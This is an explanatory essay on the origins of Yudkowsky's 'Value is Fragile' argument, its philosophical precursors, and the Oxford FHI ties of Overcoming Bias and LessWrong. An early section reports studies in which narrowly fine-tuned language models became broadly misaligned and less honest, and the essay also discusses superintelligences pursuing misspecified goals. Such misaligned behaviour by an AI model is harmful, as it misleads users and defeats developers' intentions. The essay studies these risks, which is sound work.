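More encouragingly, they also found that the pattern of which values resemble each other was very similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. In "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky had worried that an enormous number of concepts fit any set of examples, and in principle these models could have arranged the same values in many unrelated ways. However, the models had all learned from human writing, so they could also share the same mistakes.

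The experiment does not test whether near misses are fatal. A model slightly less honest than its developers intended is a near miss, but it chooses between two actions in a story rather than rearranging the world to get as much as possible of what it values.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a small amount of bad behaviour can have a more alarming side effect. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure computer code also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This is evidence about how reliably training produces the values that developers want. It resembles fragility because a small change in the training data does widespread damage, but the model's values may have changed a great deal, so the effect does not show how much harm a small difference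 in values would do.

Studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the training adjusts only a tiny part of the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They counted a model only if the effect appeared reliably when they repeated the training from different random starting points, a demanding standard. The two results are compatible if many models can go wrong in this way but few do so every time.

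Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the broad misbehaviour appeared late, after a model had almost finished learning its narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping the training early. When they used medical data instead of code, stopping early prevented the model from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. That makes the problem look like a matter of careful engineering. But larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment in the medical experiments, and the most capable models tend to be large.

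Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that bad behaviour spreads in a pattern, which matters because developers would have little hope of testing for it if it spread unpredictably. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour over 12 combinations of model and data. They found no single direction of "misalignment" that carried over from one badly trained model to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the damage was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict where it would be worst.

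This resembles Grace's picture of learned errors more than a list with an item missing. The damage is gradual and is worst near the bad examples, but it can still be severe. In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

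The researchers then tried to repair the model without retraining it. They took a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to honesty in the original model and added it to the damaged one as it answered. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the damage. So the model had kept a usable representation of honesty while behaving less honestly, as you would expect if knowing a value and acting on it are separate. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so restoring one value did not restore all the others.

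## Which older ideas did the argument draw on, and where were they worked out?

Yudkowsky's posts link mostly to his own earlier posts, and only some credit anyone else. He named a source for parts of the argument, but earlier writers had said very similar things about other parts and the posts don't mention them. He may have read those writers, picked up the ideas second-hand or thought of them himself.

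### Many goods instead of one

Moral philosophers were familiar with the idea that several different things are good in themselves long before 2007. W. D. Ross, a philosopher at Oxford, named four in *The Right and the Good* (1930): virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. He argued by comparing imaginary universes. In one comparison, two universes contain the same amounts of virtue and pleasure, but the people in one understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought that universe was clearly better, and concluded that knowledge must be good in itself.

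Yudkowsky argued similarly in "Value is Fragile" when he removed one value from an imagined mind and asked what the resulting future would be worth. But Ross concluded only that a universe with less knowledge is worse, not that it is worth almost nothing.

William Frankena, at the University of Michigan, gave a much longer list in his textbook *Ethics*. Arbital quotes the full list, which starts with life, consciousness and activity, continues through truth, beauty, friendship and a just distribution of goods, and ends with adventure, novelty and a good reputation. None of Yudkowsky's main posts names Ross or Frankena. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, his 2011 conference paper, cites Frankena's book, so he probably found the list later and used it as support. The list also counts a little against his worry that people forget their most important values when they write them down, because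 it includes consciousness, truth and novelty, roughly the three things that his imagined minds lack. But naming these values is much easier than defining them for a machine.

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the post that argues for plural values, Yudkowsky credits one point to a different source, a paper by "Sober and Wilson", though he could not remember which paper. They are presumably Elliott Sober, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist at Binghamton University in New York, who often wrote together. The point is that happiness may be a result of everything we do, and even the most important result, without being the only thing we care about. Anyone who wants to reduce all values to happiness has to show that nothing else counts at all.

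Most philosophers already agreed with Yudkowsky that pleasure is not the only thing good in itself. *In Defense of Happiness*, a paper that defends the minority view, admits that philosophers had all but abandoned this doctrine of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. Yudkowsky was arguing against others, such as the writer Sam Harris and the futurist Greg Stock.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, who taught philosophy at Harvard, imagined in *The Experience Machine* (1974) that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences for the next two years, come out briefly to choose the next batch, and forget while inside that none of it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life and gave three reasons: we want to do things and not only feel that we are doing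 them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that wants certain feelings but doesn't care whether they match the facts, and so ends up as "its own experience machine". Yudkowsky did not name Nozick, but judging by the phrase, the example almost certainly came from Nozick's work.

Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by another route in his 2007 post on happiness. Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would then make sure never to take them. He decided that a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and somebody enjoys it. For the same reason, he saw no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where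 nobody will see them. Two of the three examples in "Value is Fragile" were therefore already implicit in this post, fourteen months earlier. One is a mind that has become an experience machine, and so makes no real discoveries, and the other is a mind that makes discoveries with nobody there to savour them.

Frankena's long list of goods does not refute the view that every ingredient of a good life is an experience, but the experience machine might. As Kraut (2024) explains, someone can hold that view and still believe that a good life has many ingredients, of which pleasure is only one.

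Nozick's conclusion was also weaker than the one Yudkowsky needed. In 1974 he called plugging into the experience machine "a kind of suicide", which suggests that very little of worth would be left. But in 1989 he said the question was whether life on the machine would be the best possible life, not whether it would be better than something terrible such as torture. He also thought the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses. His later position supports the view that contact with reality is valuable, but not that everything else is worthless without it.

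G. E. Moore, at Cambridge, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ greatly from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does bare awareness, but that awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. If many goods combine like this, losing one can reduce the total value by far more than that good was worth alone. Yudkowsky's remarks about discoveries and the screensaver are very similar, but neither post mentions Moore.

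### Desires left over from evolution

Yudkowsky took the title of his post *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* from a 1992 chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which he cited. According to Edge's *John Tooby (1952-2023)*, Tooby earned his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he and Cosmides founded a centre for evolutionary psychology. They built on the work of earlier biologists, including George Williams at Stony Brook in New York and Richard Dawkins at Oxford.

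Their idea was that animals act on habits and desires that helped their ancestors leave descendants, and keep doing so when conditions change, rather than trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If their taste buds worked to maximise fitness, lettuce would begin to taste delicious and cheeseburgers would not.

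Tooby and Cosmides drew their distinction to tell scientists how to explain behaviour, and Yudkowsky used it in *Thou Art Godshatter* to explain how one goal can turn into many. He added that human ancestors evolved the ability to plan long after animals had begun to find things like food and sex rewarding, so they used planning to get more of those rewards. Selection could not go back and replace them all with a single desire for descendants.

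Yudkowsky added the comparison of evolution to a designer that failed to pass on its own goal. The word "godshatter" came from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel by Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University.

### Foxes, rabbits and beetles

The story of the burning building briefly refers to a dispute in biology, which Yudkowsky had described more fully two and a half weeks earlier in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, at the University of Aberdeen, and others had proposed that animals hold back from breeding so that their group does not run out of food. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, recalls that biologists once explained all sorts of things this way, even the submission of weaker animals to stronger ones.

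The difficulty is that foxes that do not hold back will eat the rabbits that the others have spared. Yudkowsky gave the condition for restraint to spread as

C / B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is how much it benefits its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If restraint costs a fox one cub and lets its neighbours raise five more, neighbours must be more than 20% related on this measure. In a simulation he described, restraint cost 3% of an animal's fitness, and groups made up entirely of restrained animals did twice as well as selfish ones. With 25 animals in a group, both types survived. With 50, only the selfish ones did.

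Williams published the best-known attack on the theory in 1966. Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, adds that David Lack and John Maynard Smith shared Williams's views, and that Wynne-Edwards understood that such traits needed selection between groups but thought this selection was much more common than the evidence warranted. The usual story that the theory was completely defeated may be too simple. Hawkins notes that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould came to see it differently, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that the theory later revived in another form.

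His argument depends more on the laboratory experiment that Michael Wade, at the University of Chicago, published in 1976 than on who won. Wade bred flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults, and the result was cannibalism. The experiment is the closest example in the posts to a real Outcome Pump, a mindless process that meets its target in a way nobody wanted.

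### Literal wishes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given a similar warning about machines in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) recalled several stories in which magic takes people literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. His son is killed by machinery at work, and the factory sends £200 as consolation. Wiener thought a machine trained on war games could do something similar. If the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

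He therefore advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He was especially worried that a machine might work so fast that it finished before its owners understood what it was doing. Knowing how to stop it would not help them if they did not know that they should. Grace raised this problem of timely correction in 2019.

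*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* does not mention Wiener. In a 2013 post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong user pointed out the strong overlap between Wiener and Yudkowsky but did not show that one had influenced the other. Both men wrote about genies, so they could have got the idea separately from the same old stories. Wiener blamed incomplete communication between people and machines but did not try to explain why the right purpose is so hard to state. Yudkowsky did, arguing that there is a great deal to communicate.

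### Paperclips and a false utopia

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence that turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories because its well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. Bostrom was then at Oxford's Philosophy Faculty, and FHI did not yet exist.

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. LessWrong's page *Paperclip maximizer* credits Yudkowsky, who wrote about it on the transhumanist mailing list Extropians. The message usually cited is from 11 March 2003, but it is uncertain in which month Bostrom wrote his paper. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. He has also said that he meant something different by it, namely that people might give a machine some other goal and find that its internal workings had settled on an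 arbitrary one. "Value is Fragile" uses paperclips without crediting anyone.

The two men knew each other's work. When Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, he cited *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a long technical report for SIAI. Bostrom also suggested asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) developed a similar proposal in detail.

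### What was new?

The link Yudkowsky's posts make between plural values and a powerful optimiser looks original. Ross, Frankena and Nozick wrote about what is good, but not about a machine that pursues part of it as far as possible. Wiener wrote about such machines but had no theory of human values. Yudkowsky also used evolution to explain why human values are so numerous and why another mind would not simply arrive at them.

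The other is the claim that a near miss could be almost as bad as a complete failure. Bostrom came close to it in his paper when, after the paperclip example, he described a subtler danger. A superintelligence might create a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. This warning about a near miss already connects plural goods with a powerful machine. Bostrom had also explained that the machine would not correct itself, because changing its top goal would make it less likely to achieve the goal it has.

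Bostrom saw the danger before Yudkowsky did, but he gave it one sentence and said only that it could happen. He did not say which things were essential, or that losing one of them would make the rest worthless. He was also fairly relaxed about how the benefits were shared, because they might be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim and gave three examples to support it.

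This stronger claim is the most original and most doubtful part of the argument. The borrowed parts, that people value many things and that evolution did not make spreading their genes their goal, have much better support.

The borrowed ideas also came from many places. The philosophers worked at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Michigan, and the scientists at universities including MIT, Chicago, Santa Barbara and Aberdeen. The literal-minded genie, another borrowed idea, is older than most of these universities.

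## How far were the blogs Oxford's?

Ross and Bostrom worked at Oxford, but the fragility argument has a more direct link to the university, because Yudkowsky published it on a blog that carried the name of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. How much this link matters depends on what else the institute did for the blog.

### The terms on the welcome pages

According to its introduction, Overcoming Bias was "brought to you by" FHI at Oxford University. A disclaimer followed, stating that the views on the forum belonged to individuals only and that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed them. Authors kept the copyright in their posts. Anyone who wanted to become an author had to write to Hanson's George Mason University address.

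Because Yudkowsky owned the copyright to his posts, he did not need FHI's permission to copy them to a new site or turn them into a book.

LessWrong's first "About" page used nearly the same wording. It again said that FHI "brought" the site to its readers, but its disclaimer was milder, saying only that FHI and Oxford did not "necessarily" endorse any specific view there. Authors still kept their copyright, though the site reserved a non-exclusive right to move, archive or reprint their writing.

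Broadcasters use "brought to you by" to introduce a sponsor. A sponsor may pay all the bills or none of them, so we can't infer much about Oxford's role from the phrase alone.

### What FHI paid for

FHI probably spent little or nothing on Overcoming Bias. The blog's "About" page, in a version from 2013 or later, listed several affiliated organisations as "supporting" it but stated that none of them had paid the bloggers. Hanson was running the blog alone by then, so the page is good evidence about him and weaker evidence about the earlier contributors. The blog did receive some indirect support, since Bostrom drew an Oxford salary while he wrote his posts and Yudkowsky worked for SIAI while he wrote his.

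FHI also had little money. It started in 2005 with funding from what is now the Oxford Martin School, an umbrella for research institutes at the university (Oxford Martin School, *The Future of Humanity Institute*). Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. They sometimes had to study less relevant topics, he writes, "just to pay the bills".

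In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the two organisations to decide which to donate to. A commenter on the post found in FHI's reports that its budget was £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the next year, when Overcoming Bias opened. A research fellow earned about £45,000, so a full-time editor on the same pay would have used about a sixth of the second budget. FHI probably would not have paid for one when Hanson was doing the work for nothing.

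Sotala noticed that both SIAI and FHI claimed credit for LessWrong, which had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. He credited SIAI, because Yudkowsky had largely created the site and Sotala was not sure what FHI had contributed. He also counted the Sequences, about a million words, as SIAI's work.

In a comment on Sotala's post, Carl Shulman, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias, described FHI's contribution as "Primarily endorsement, a link, and Robin Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias". He added that Hanson was an unpaid research associate of FHI. Hanson's salary came from George Mason University in Virginia, so his writing was at least as much Virginia's contribution as Oxford's. That leaves the endorsement and the link. The endorsement does not contradict the disclaimers, because an institute can recommend a site without vouching for every post on it.

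A one-sentence comment is weak evidence, but others had the same impression. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* also describes FHI's direct contributions to LessWrong as minimal.

FHI nevertheless counted the blogs among its achievements. Sandberg lists the start of Overcoming Bias under outreach rather than academic research, and calls it "of particular note". Rice cites FHI's report for 2005 to 2007 as one source for the institute's early support of Overcoming Bias, and its report for 2008 to 2009 as a source on LessWrong. A small institute that depends on grants and donations has good reason to mention a popular website it helped to launch, so these reports are better evidence that FHI wanted the association than of how much work it did. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He remembers the blog as a forum "for many years", although it was a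 group blog for little more than two.

### The Oxford contributors

Five of the 21 people on the early list of contributors had posts at FHI or close ties to it: Bostrom, Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane. The list includes every researcher who, by Rice's dates, had joined FHI by the end of 2006, except Rafaela Hillerbrand, who arrived that December. So FHI's staff seem to have meant to take part.

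In practice they wrote little. The LessWrong Wiki lists the author of each of the first 48 posts, which appeared between 20 November and 14 December 2006.

| Author | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 24 | 50% |
| Hal Finney | 9 | 19% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 | 10% |
| Bostrom, Kahane and Shackel together | 5 | 10% |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 | 6% |
| Two others | 2 | 4% |

Bostrom and Kahane wrote two posts each and Shackel wrote one. Sandberg and Roache wrote none. Finney, a transhumanist with no position at FHI, wrote nearly twice as many posts as all the Oxford contributors together.

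These few posts helped define the blog's subject. On 25 November Bostrom proposed that a bias is a non-rational factor that systematically pushes someone's beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson answered that bias is better understood as error that people could avoid with little effort, and Yudkowsky suggested starting from observed patterns of mistakes instead of a definition. Bostrom, FHI's director, was one of three contributors to this exchange. None of the five Oxford posts was about AI.

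Oxford's share did not recover as the blog grew. Yudkowsky's *Misc Meta* lists the eight most frequent authors in late 2007, of whom only Bostrom was on FHI's staff at the time. Stuart Armstrong, who is also on the list, did not join FHI until 2011.

FHI's staff had little incentive to blog. Sandberg recalls strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise as such. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the staff published 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books.

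Bostrom used the blog for serious research at least once. On 1 January 2009 he proposed in a post that someone unsure which moral theory is right should treat the theories like parties in a parliament. Sandberg cites the post as the source of the idea and traces later work on moral uncertainty, including a 2020 book, partly to it. The post came out four weeks before "Value is Fragile" and is the best example of Overcoming Bias serving as an outlet for Oxford philosophy.

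### Who made the decisions?

Hanson chose the contributors, and in *Contributors: Be Half Accessible* he asked them to make half of their posts accessible to a wide audience. He explained that he and his colleagues had intended a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts, and warned that most readers would leave if they found mainly formal discussions of epistemology.

By late 2007 Yudkowsky was also managing parts of the site. He announced a new welcome page and reported that the list of contributors now included only people with at least three posts. After one of his political posts reached the top of Reddit, he discussed with readers whether the blog should publish more like it. The following year, he set out the options for the blog's future. An economist in Virginia and an employee of SIAI were making these decisions, which shaped the blog. Bostrom may have advised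 them privately, but none of the published rules required contributors to get FHI's approval for individual posts.

The rules therefore gave FHI no formal role in writing "Value is Fragile" and no say over its text. The institute could have withdrawn its name from the blog if it had disliked the post.

### What was FHI studying at the time?

FHI's own researchers were mostly not working on the same problem in 2007 and 2008, which makes it less likely that their work influenced the argument. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as whether people should use drugs or devices to improve their memory. Sandberg describes three interests that gradually emerged from this period: technologies that could change the human condition, risks to humanity's future, and methods for thinking well about such uncertain things.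 The last was very close to the official subject of Overcoming Bias, errors of judgement, so FHI had an intellectual reason to sponsor the blog.

Members of FHI had discussed the danger from AI for years, and it was among the risks that worried them most. But Sandberg says it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". That changed after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was growing too long. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

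The institute's output for 2008 to 2010 fits this account. Its report for those years highlighted 22 journal articles. Sotala found that they had 59 citations between them, 39 of them to one paper on cognitive enhancement. Two of the three events FHI organised were also about cognitive enhancement, and the third was about governing under uncertainty. For half of the period, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff.

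Yudkowsky had therefore finished his main posts on value about two years before FHI made AI a main research topic. However, he and Bostrom cited each other's work and met at events such as FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics. These contacts make some influence likely in both directions, but they could have happened without the blog's sponsorship.

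### How early readers described the blog

Many readers took the Oxford name to mean that Overcoming Bias was an FHI blog. Three days after it opened, the post *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* described it as "part of" FHI. POSIWID's post *Overcoming Bias* (March 2007) called it "hosted by" the institute, as did a blogger whose words appear among the early comments on Overcoming Bias. The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Big Picture Questions for Humanity from 'Overcoming Bias'*, introduced it as from FHI and quoted the institute's mission statement. He then recommended two posts, one on thinking outside the box and one on "cached thoughts", both by Yudkowsky. A reader of Dean's page could easily have concluded that Yudkowsky worked in Oxford.

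The POSIWID blogger went further and tried to explain the blog's outlook by its supposed owner, FHI. He considered it a kind of bias to look for technical remedies rather than the causes of a problem, and pointed out that James Martin, a noted technology optimist, had partly funded the institute. But Martin's money went to the institute, not the blog, and Hanson had set out the blog's aims. The blogger himself noticed that the contributors tended to discuss causes more than remedies.

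People who knew Hanson described the blog differently. At the launch, *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, a post on the prediction-market site Midas Oracle, called it Hanson's group blog and did not mention Oxford. The post's writer expected 14 authors, five of them from the field of prediction markets. In August 2007, a commenter on Econlib (2007) likewise referred to Hanson and "his OvercomingBias blog". When McCluskey announced in *New blog* (2006) that he had started writing there, he mentioned neither Oxford nor Hanson.

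These are only a handful of descriptions, but the difference between them makes sense. Someone who found the blog through a link would learn about it from the welcome page, where Oxford's name was prominent. Two of the people who connected the blog with Oxford copied much of that page's text. Their descriptions are good evidence of how the blog was presented, but they do not independently confirm that FHI ran it.

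### An Oxford venue or an Oxford label?

One could see Overcoming Bias as an Oxford venue that was open to outside writers. FHI put its name to the blog, nearly all its researchers signed up, its director wrote posts, and the subject matched one of the institute's interests. Hanson also had a title at FHI. A university seminar is still considered the university's when most of the speakers are visitors, as is often the case.

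But a university that runs a seminar usually chooses the speakers and provides the room. Hanson, who was in Virginia, chose the writers for Overcoming Bias, and there is no sign that Oxford paid for anything beyond the salaries of its own staff. Oxford's own people did run a different blog, Practical Ethics, which started in November 2007. Rice describes it as managed by an FHI programme together with the Uehiro Centre, another Oxford institute.

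It is therefore more accurate to call Overcoming Bias an independent blog with an Oxford label. That description fits 2008 better than the first weeks, when Bostrom was helping to define the subject, and it fits LessWrong better still, because FHI contributed even less there. The label did have some value. A commenter on Sotala's post observed that FHI could add credibility because it belonged to Oxford, and an unknown blog about bias and superhuman machines needed credibility. Some people may have read Yudkowsky's posts because of the university's name. If so, Oxford helped the argument find an audience, but that does not mean it helped produce the argument.

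### How the tie ended

Once Overcoming Bias was Hanson's alone, its tie to FHI faded without a clear end date. By 2013 or later, the blog's disclaimer no longer mentioned Oxford and distinguished Hanson's views from those of George Mason University and the Commonwealth of Virginia. Hanson himself remained a research associate of FHI until it closed, according to his university page.

On LessWrong, the sponsorship line appeared on the original version of the site, which ran from February 2009 to March 2018 according to a later note on the "About" page. The line may therefore have stayed up for as long as nine years, but the sponsorship itself may have ended earlier.

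The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024 because of a conflict within Oxford. The closing statement on its website describes growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

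## Where were the writers, the software company and the readers?

Overcoming Bias carried Oxford's name, but neither of its two main writers lived there. Yudkowsky worked in the San Francisco Bay Area and Hanson in Virginia. LessWrong's software came from a company whose founder lives in Melbourne, Australia. The readers are harder to locate, because no LessWrong survey counted them by country until late 2012, almost four years after "Value is Fragile" came out.

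### The writers

SIAI moved to Silicon Valley, in the southern part of the Bay Area, in 2005. According to the institute's announcement, quoted in AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, Yudkowsky had been in the area since February. The institute hoped the move would keep it in better contact with its donors and help it find staff and collaborators. Yudkowsky had therefore been in California for nearly three years when he began the posts on complex values.

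*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) gives SIAI's address as Palo Alto. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, less than three months before Overcoming Bias opened. Yudkowsky wrote it for a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Cirkovic, so he was already working with Oxford from California.

The best evidence of where he lived while he was writing about values is a series of invitations to meet readers. In February 2008 he told them he would be at a restaurant in Millbrae. In November he announced a meeting in Menlo Park, where he planned to stay in the background, and in July 2009 he was one of three people named in the title of an invitation to Santa Clara. These towns and Palo Alto all lie south of San Francisco, within about 30 miles of one another. He was very probably in the same area on the day he finished "Value is Fragile", though the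 invitations don't prove it.

Hanson lived on the other side of the country but had spent much of his career in California. According to the biography in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, he left the University of Chicago in 1984 and spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext, partly at Lockheed and NASA. In the evenings he met the futurists and programmers of Xanadu, an early hypertext project. He then earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and held a fellowship at Berkeley. Silicon Valley may therefore have influenced the blog through Hanson, its editor, as well as through Yudkowsky. But Hanson had left California years before the blog opened, and he wrote that at George Mason he found the wide-ranging conversations he had lacked since Xanadu.

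The early list of 21 contributors gives only their names, and many commenters used a first name or a pseudonym, so nobody can now say with confidence how many of them lived in California.

Some of the writers already knew one another from international mailing lists. Yudkowsky had belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group with a busy list, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Hanson had written for the group's magazine, *Extropy*. In January 1998, Wei Dai, who later commented on "Value is Fragile", started a list about the theory that all possible worlds exist. People had discussed superintelligent AI on another list, SL4, since February 2000. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* named five of the blog's writers as transhumanists, so five is a reasonable guess at how many had met this way, but nobody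 seems to have counted.

### The software

Overcoming Bias ran on TypePad, a commercial blogging service. *Timeline of the rationality community* gives the address of a January 2009 post, which begins with "robinhanson.typepad.com". The account was therefore in Hanson's name, as one would expect, since he edited the blog and Oxford only sponsored it.

LessWrong needed software that let readers vote on posts and comments. The news site Reddit had released its code in June 2008, as Willison (2008) noted at the time in *18th June 2008*. The domain name lesswrong.com dates from 10 December of that year. The following January, the programmer Wesley Moore joined Tricycle Developments, later called Trike Apps, and began turning the Reddit code into a community blog. In *My First New Site is Live*, Moore (2009) called it his first project in the programming language Python. Readers soon sent him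 many bug reports and feature requests.

The founder of Trike Apps, who posts on the EA Forum as "matt", writes in his profile that the company launched and hosted the original LessWrong. He studied at the University of Melbourne and divides his time between his home in that city and MIRI's office in Berkeley. The company was probably Australian, though the profile describes a later period and doesn't give the location of the servers in 2009.

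The same programmers worked on Hanson's new site. When a blogger accused him of purging Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had asked to move them and that no other author had asked the same. The four posts by the economist Justin Wolfers, for example, stayed where they were.

In late February 2009, Yudkowsky mentioned that he, "Robin" and "Nick" had been revising their plans for the two sites. Nick was probably Bostrom, in which case people in California, Virginia and Oxford were planning a site that programmers in Australia were probably building. Yudkowsky had already published the argument about values elsewhere, so the programmers did not shape it.

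### The readers

The blog's visit counter doesn't help locate its readers. Overcoming Bias' *Seven Million Visits* gives the total number of visits since November 2006, but one person can make hundreds, and Hanson pointed out that many people read the blog in ways the counter didn't record.

In the spring of 2009, LessWrong users started a thread for readers to say where they lived, with headings for North America, Europe and everywhere else. People replied from Moscow, Canberra, New Jersey and Saginaw, Michigan, among other places. One woman said only that she lived in the western United States, because so few women used the site that a more exact answer might identify her. The thread is good evidence that the site had readers on several continents within weeks of opening, but not of how many lived in each place, since it counts only those who saw it and were willing to answer.

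The first survey, also in 2009, would have been the most useful for locating the people who read the argument as it came out. Its 166 respondents had followed the two blogs for 13.6 months on average, so a typical respondent began reading in about the spring of 2008, between the posts on complex values and those on fragile values. *Survey Results* reports their age, sex, politics and religion, but not their country.

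The second survey had 1,090 respondents and left out the question again. *2011 Survey Results* reports that 302 of them had been readers since the Overcoming Bias days. In *Where do you live*, a user called Metus tried to fill the gap with a separate form asking for a country and postal code, after 24 people had answered a similar form in German. The new form was meant to help people plan meetings. Someone else then mapped the answers, but only for people in the United States, as described in *Visual map of US LW-ers*.

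*2012 Survey Results*, which covered 1,195 responses, gave the number from each country and compared it with the country's population.

| Country | Respondents | Share | Inhabitants per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 651 | 54.9% | 484,000 |
| United Kingdom | 103 | 8.7% | 604,000 |
| Canada | 74 | 6.2% | 473,000 |
| Australia | 59 | 5.0% | 390,000 |
| Germany | 54 | 4.6% | 1,519,000 |
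| Finland | 15 | 1.3% | 367,000 |
| Israel | 15 | 1.3% | 533,000 |

A little over half of the respondents lived in the United States, though Finland, Australia and Canada each had more respondents relative to their population. The Finnish figure is based on only 15 people, so a few more or fewer would change its rank, but the Australian and Canadian figures are somewhat more reliable. The table doesn't break down the United States by state or city, so it doesn't show how many of the 651 lived near San Francisco.

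All these surveys relied on volunteers, and people in some countries may have been more willing to take part. Suppose Americans made up 45% of readers and were one and a half times as likely as others to fill in the form. They would then make up 55% of the respondents, almost exactly the reported share:

(0.45 × 1.5) / (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55) ≈ 0.55

The survey's organiser had other doubts about the sample. Another user had counted 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on LessWrong, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Some of the organiser's friends in the community had not heard of the survey, including one who mostly went to meetings. People who took part mainly in person were probably concentrated in a few cities, so the survey may have missed some of the places where the community was strongest.

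There is also weak evidence that the readers of 2009 were more American than those of 2012. Of the respondents who gave their politics in 2009, 45% were libertarians and 12% were socialists. In 2012, the figures were 30% and 28%. One commenter on the 2011 results thought that LessWrong had probably gained more non-Americans, who were more likely to be socialists, and also suggested that the older readers had come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. Either explanation could account for the change on its own, so the change may not reflect where readers lived.

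Not everyone on LessWrong had read the argument. About a quarter of respondents to the 2012 survey had read nearly all of the Sequences, and 8.4% had never heard of them. The 265 respondents who had been there since Overcoming Bias are closer to the original audience, but the published table does not give their countries separately. This group also leaves out readers who had left, and those who lived near other readers may have been more likely to stay.

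### How readers began to meet

For most of 2007 the readers of Overcoming Bias knew one another only through comments. By early 2008 enough of them lived around San Francisco to hold a group dinner. According to *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae, Thu Feb 21, 7pm* (2008), 15 people would definitely come and another 27 might. Hanson, the blog's editor from Virginia, would be there too.

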